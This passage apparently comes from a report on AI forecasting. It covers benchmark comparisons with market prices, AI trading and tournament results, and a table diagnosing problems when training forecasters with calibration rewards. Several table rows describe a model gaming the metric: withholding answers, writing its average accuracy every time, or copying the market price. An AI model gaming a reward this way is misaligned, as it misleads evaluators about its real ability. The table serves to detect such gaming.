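Beating the market is harder to demonstrate. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did demonstrably worse. None did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both look better than the price if they are the only two tested. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without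 the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Some AI systems have made money betting against markets. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. A few months of profit and one tournament win are weaker evidence than repeated comparisons on shared questions, because the most successful of many competitors are partly lucky.

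These results mostly concern familiar kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. It puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

The leading systems combine searches, several models and many forecasts, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of a Brier-based reward. An evaluator can compare a newly trained forecaster's score with those of the market price and a frontier model that reads the same articles but hasn't been trained to forecast. If the forecaster sees the market price, it should score better than it would by copying that price.

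### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and Brier score improve while accuracy falls | More non-answers, or worse answers with honest confidence | Count non-answers, then require a real candidate on every question |
| The w = 1 arm is less accurate than the w = 2 arm | It withholds unlikely guesses, it has learned less, or the runs differ by chance | Require real candidates from both arms; if the gap remains across several seeds, the w = 1 arm has learned less |
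| ECE improves but AUROC stays near 0.5 | Accuracy rose under unchanged confidence, or the model writes its average accuracy every time | Compare average confidence before and after training, and plot how often the model uses each value |
| Yes-or-no forecasts pile up near 0% and 100% | Division by the standard deviation, or leaked answers | Check how often the extreme forecasts come true: if too seldom, retrain without the division; if suspiciously often, look for leaks |
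| ECE is good overall, but users find the probabilities unreliable | Overconfidence on hard questions cancels underconfidence on easy ones within the same bins, or the users' questions differ from the test | Calculate ECE separately by difficulty and topic, then on a sample of the users' questions |
| The w = 2 arm remains overconfident | Too little training, or a calibration signal too weak beside the correctness signal | Continue training; if confidence stops improving, compare with w = 1 at the same number of tokens |
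| Results are good on past events but poor on live ones | Leaks through retrieval, leaks through the model's knowledge, or a different mix of questions | Repeat the past test without articles, then only on events after the model's release, then with the live mix of topics |
| The model scores about as well as the market | It copies the price, or it has reached similar forecasts independently | Remove prices from its prompt and its articles, and test it again |
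| One arm wins on a single test period | Better forecasting, or a lucky bet on one major event | Test on another period and resample related questions as a group |
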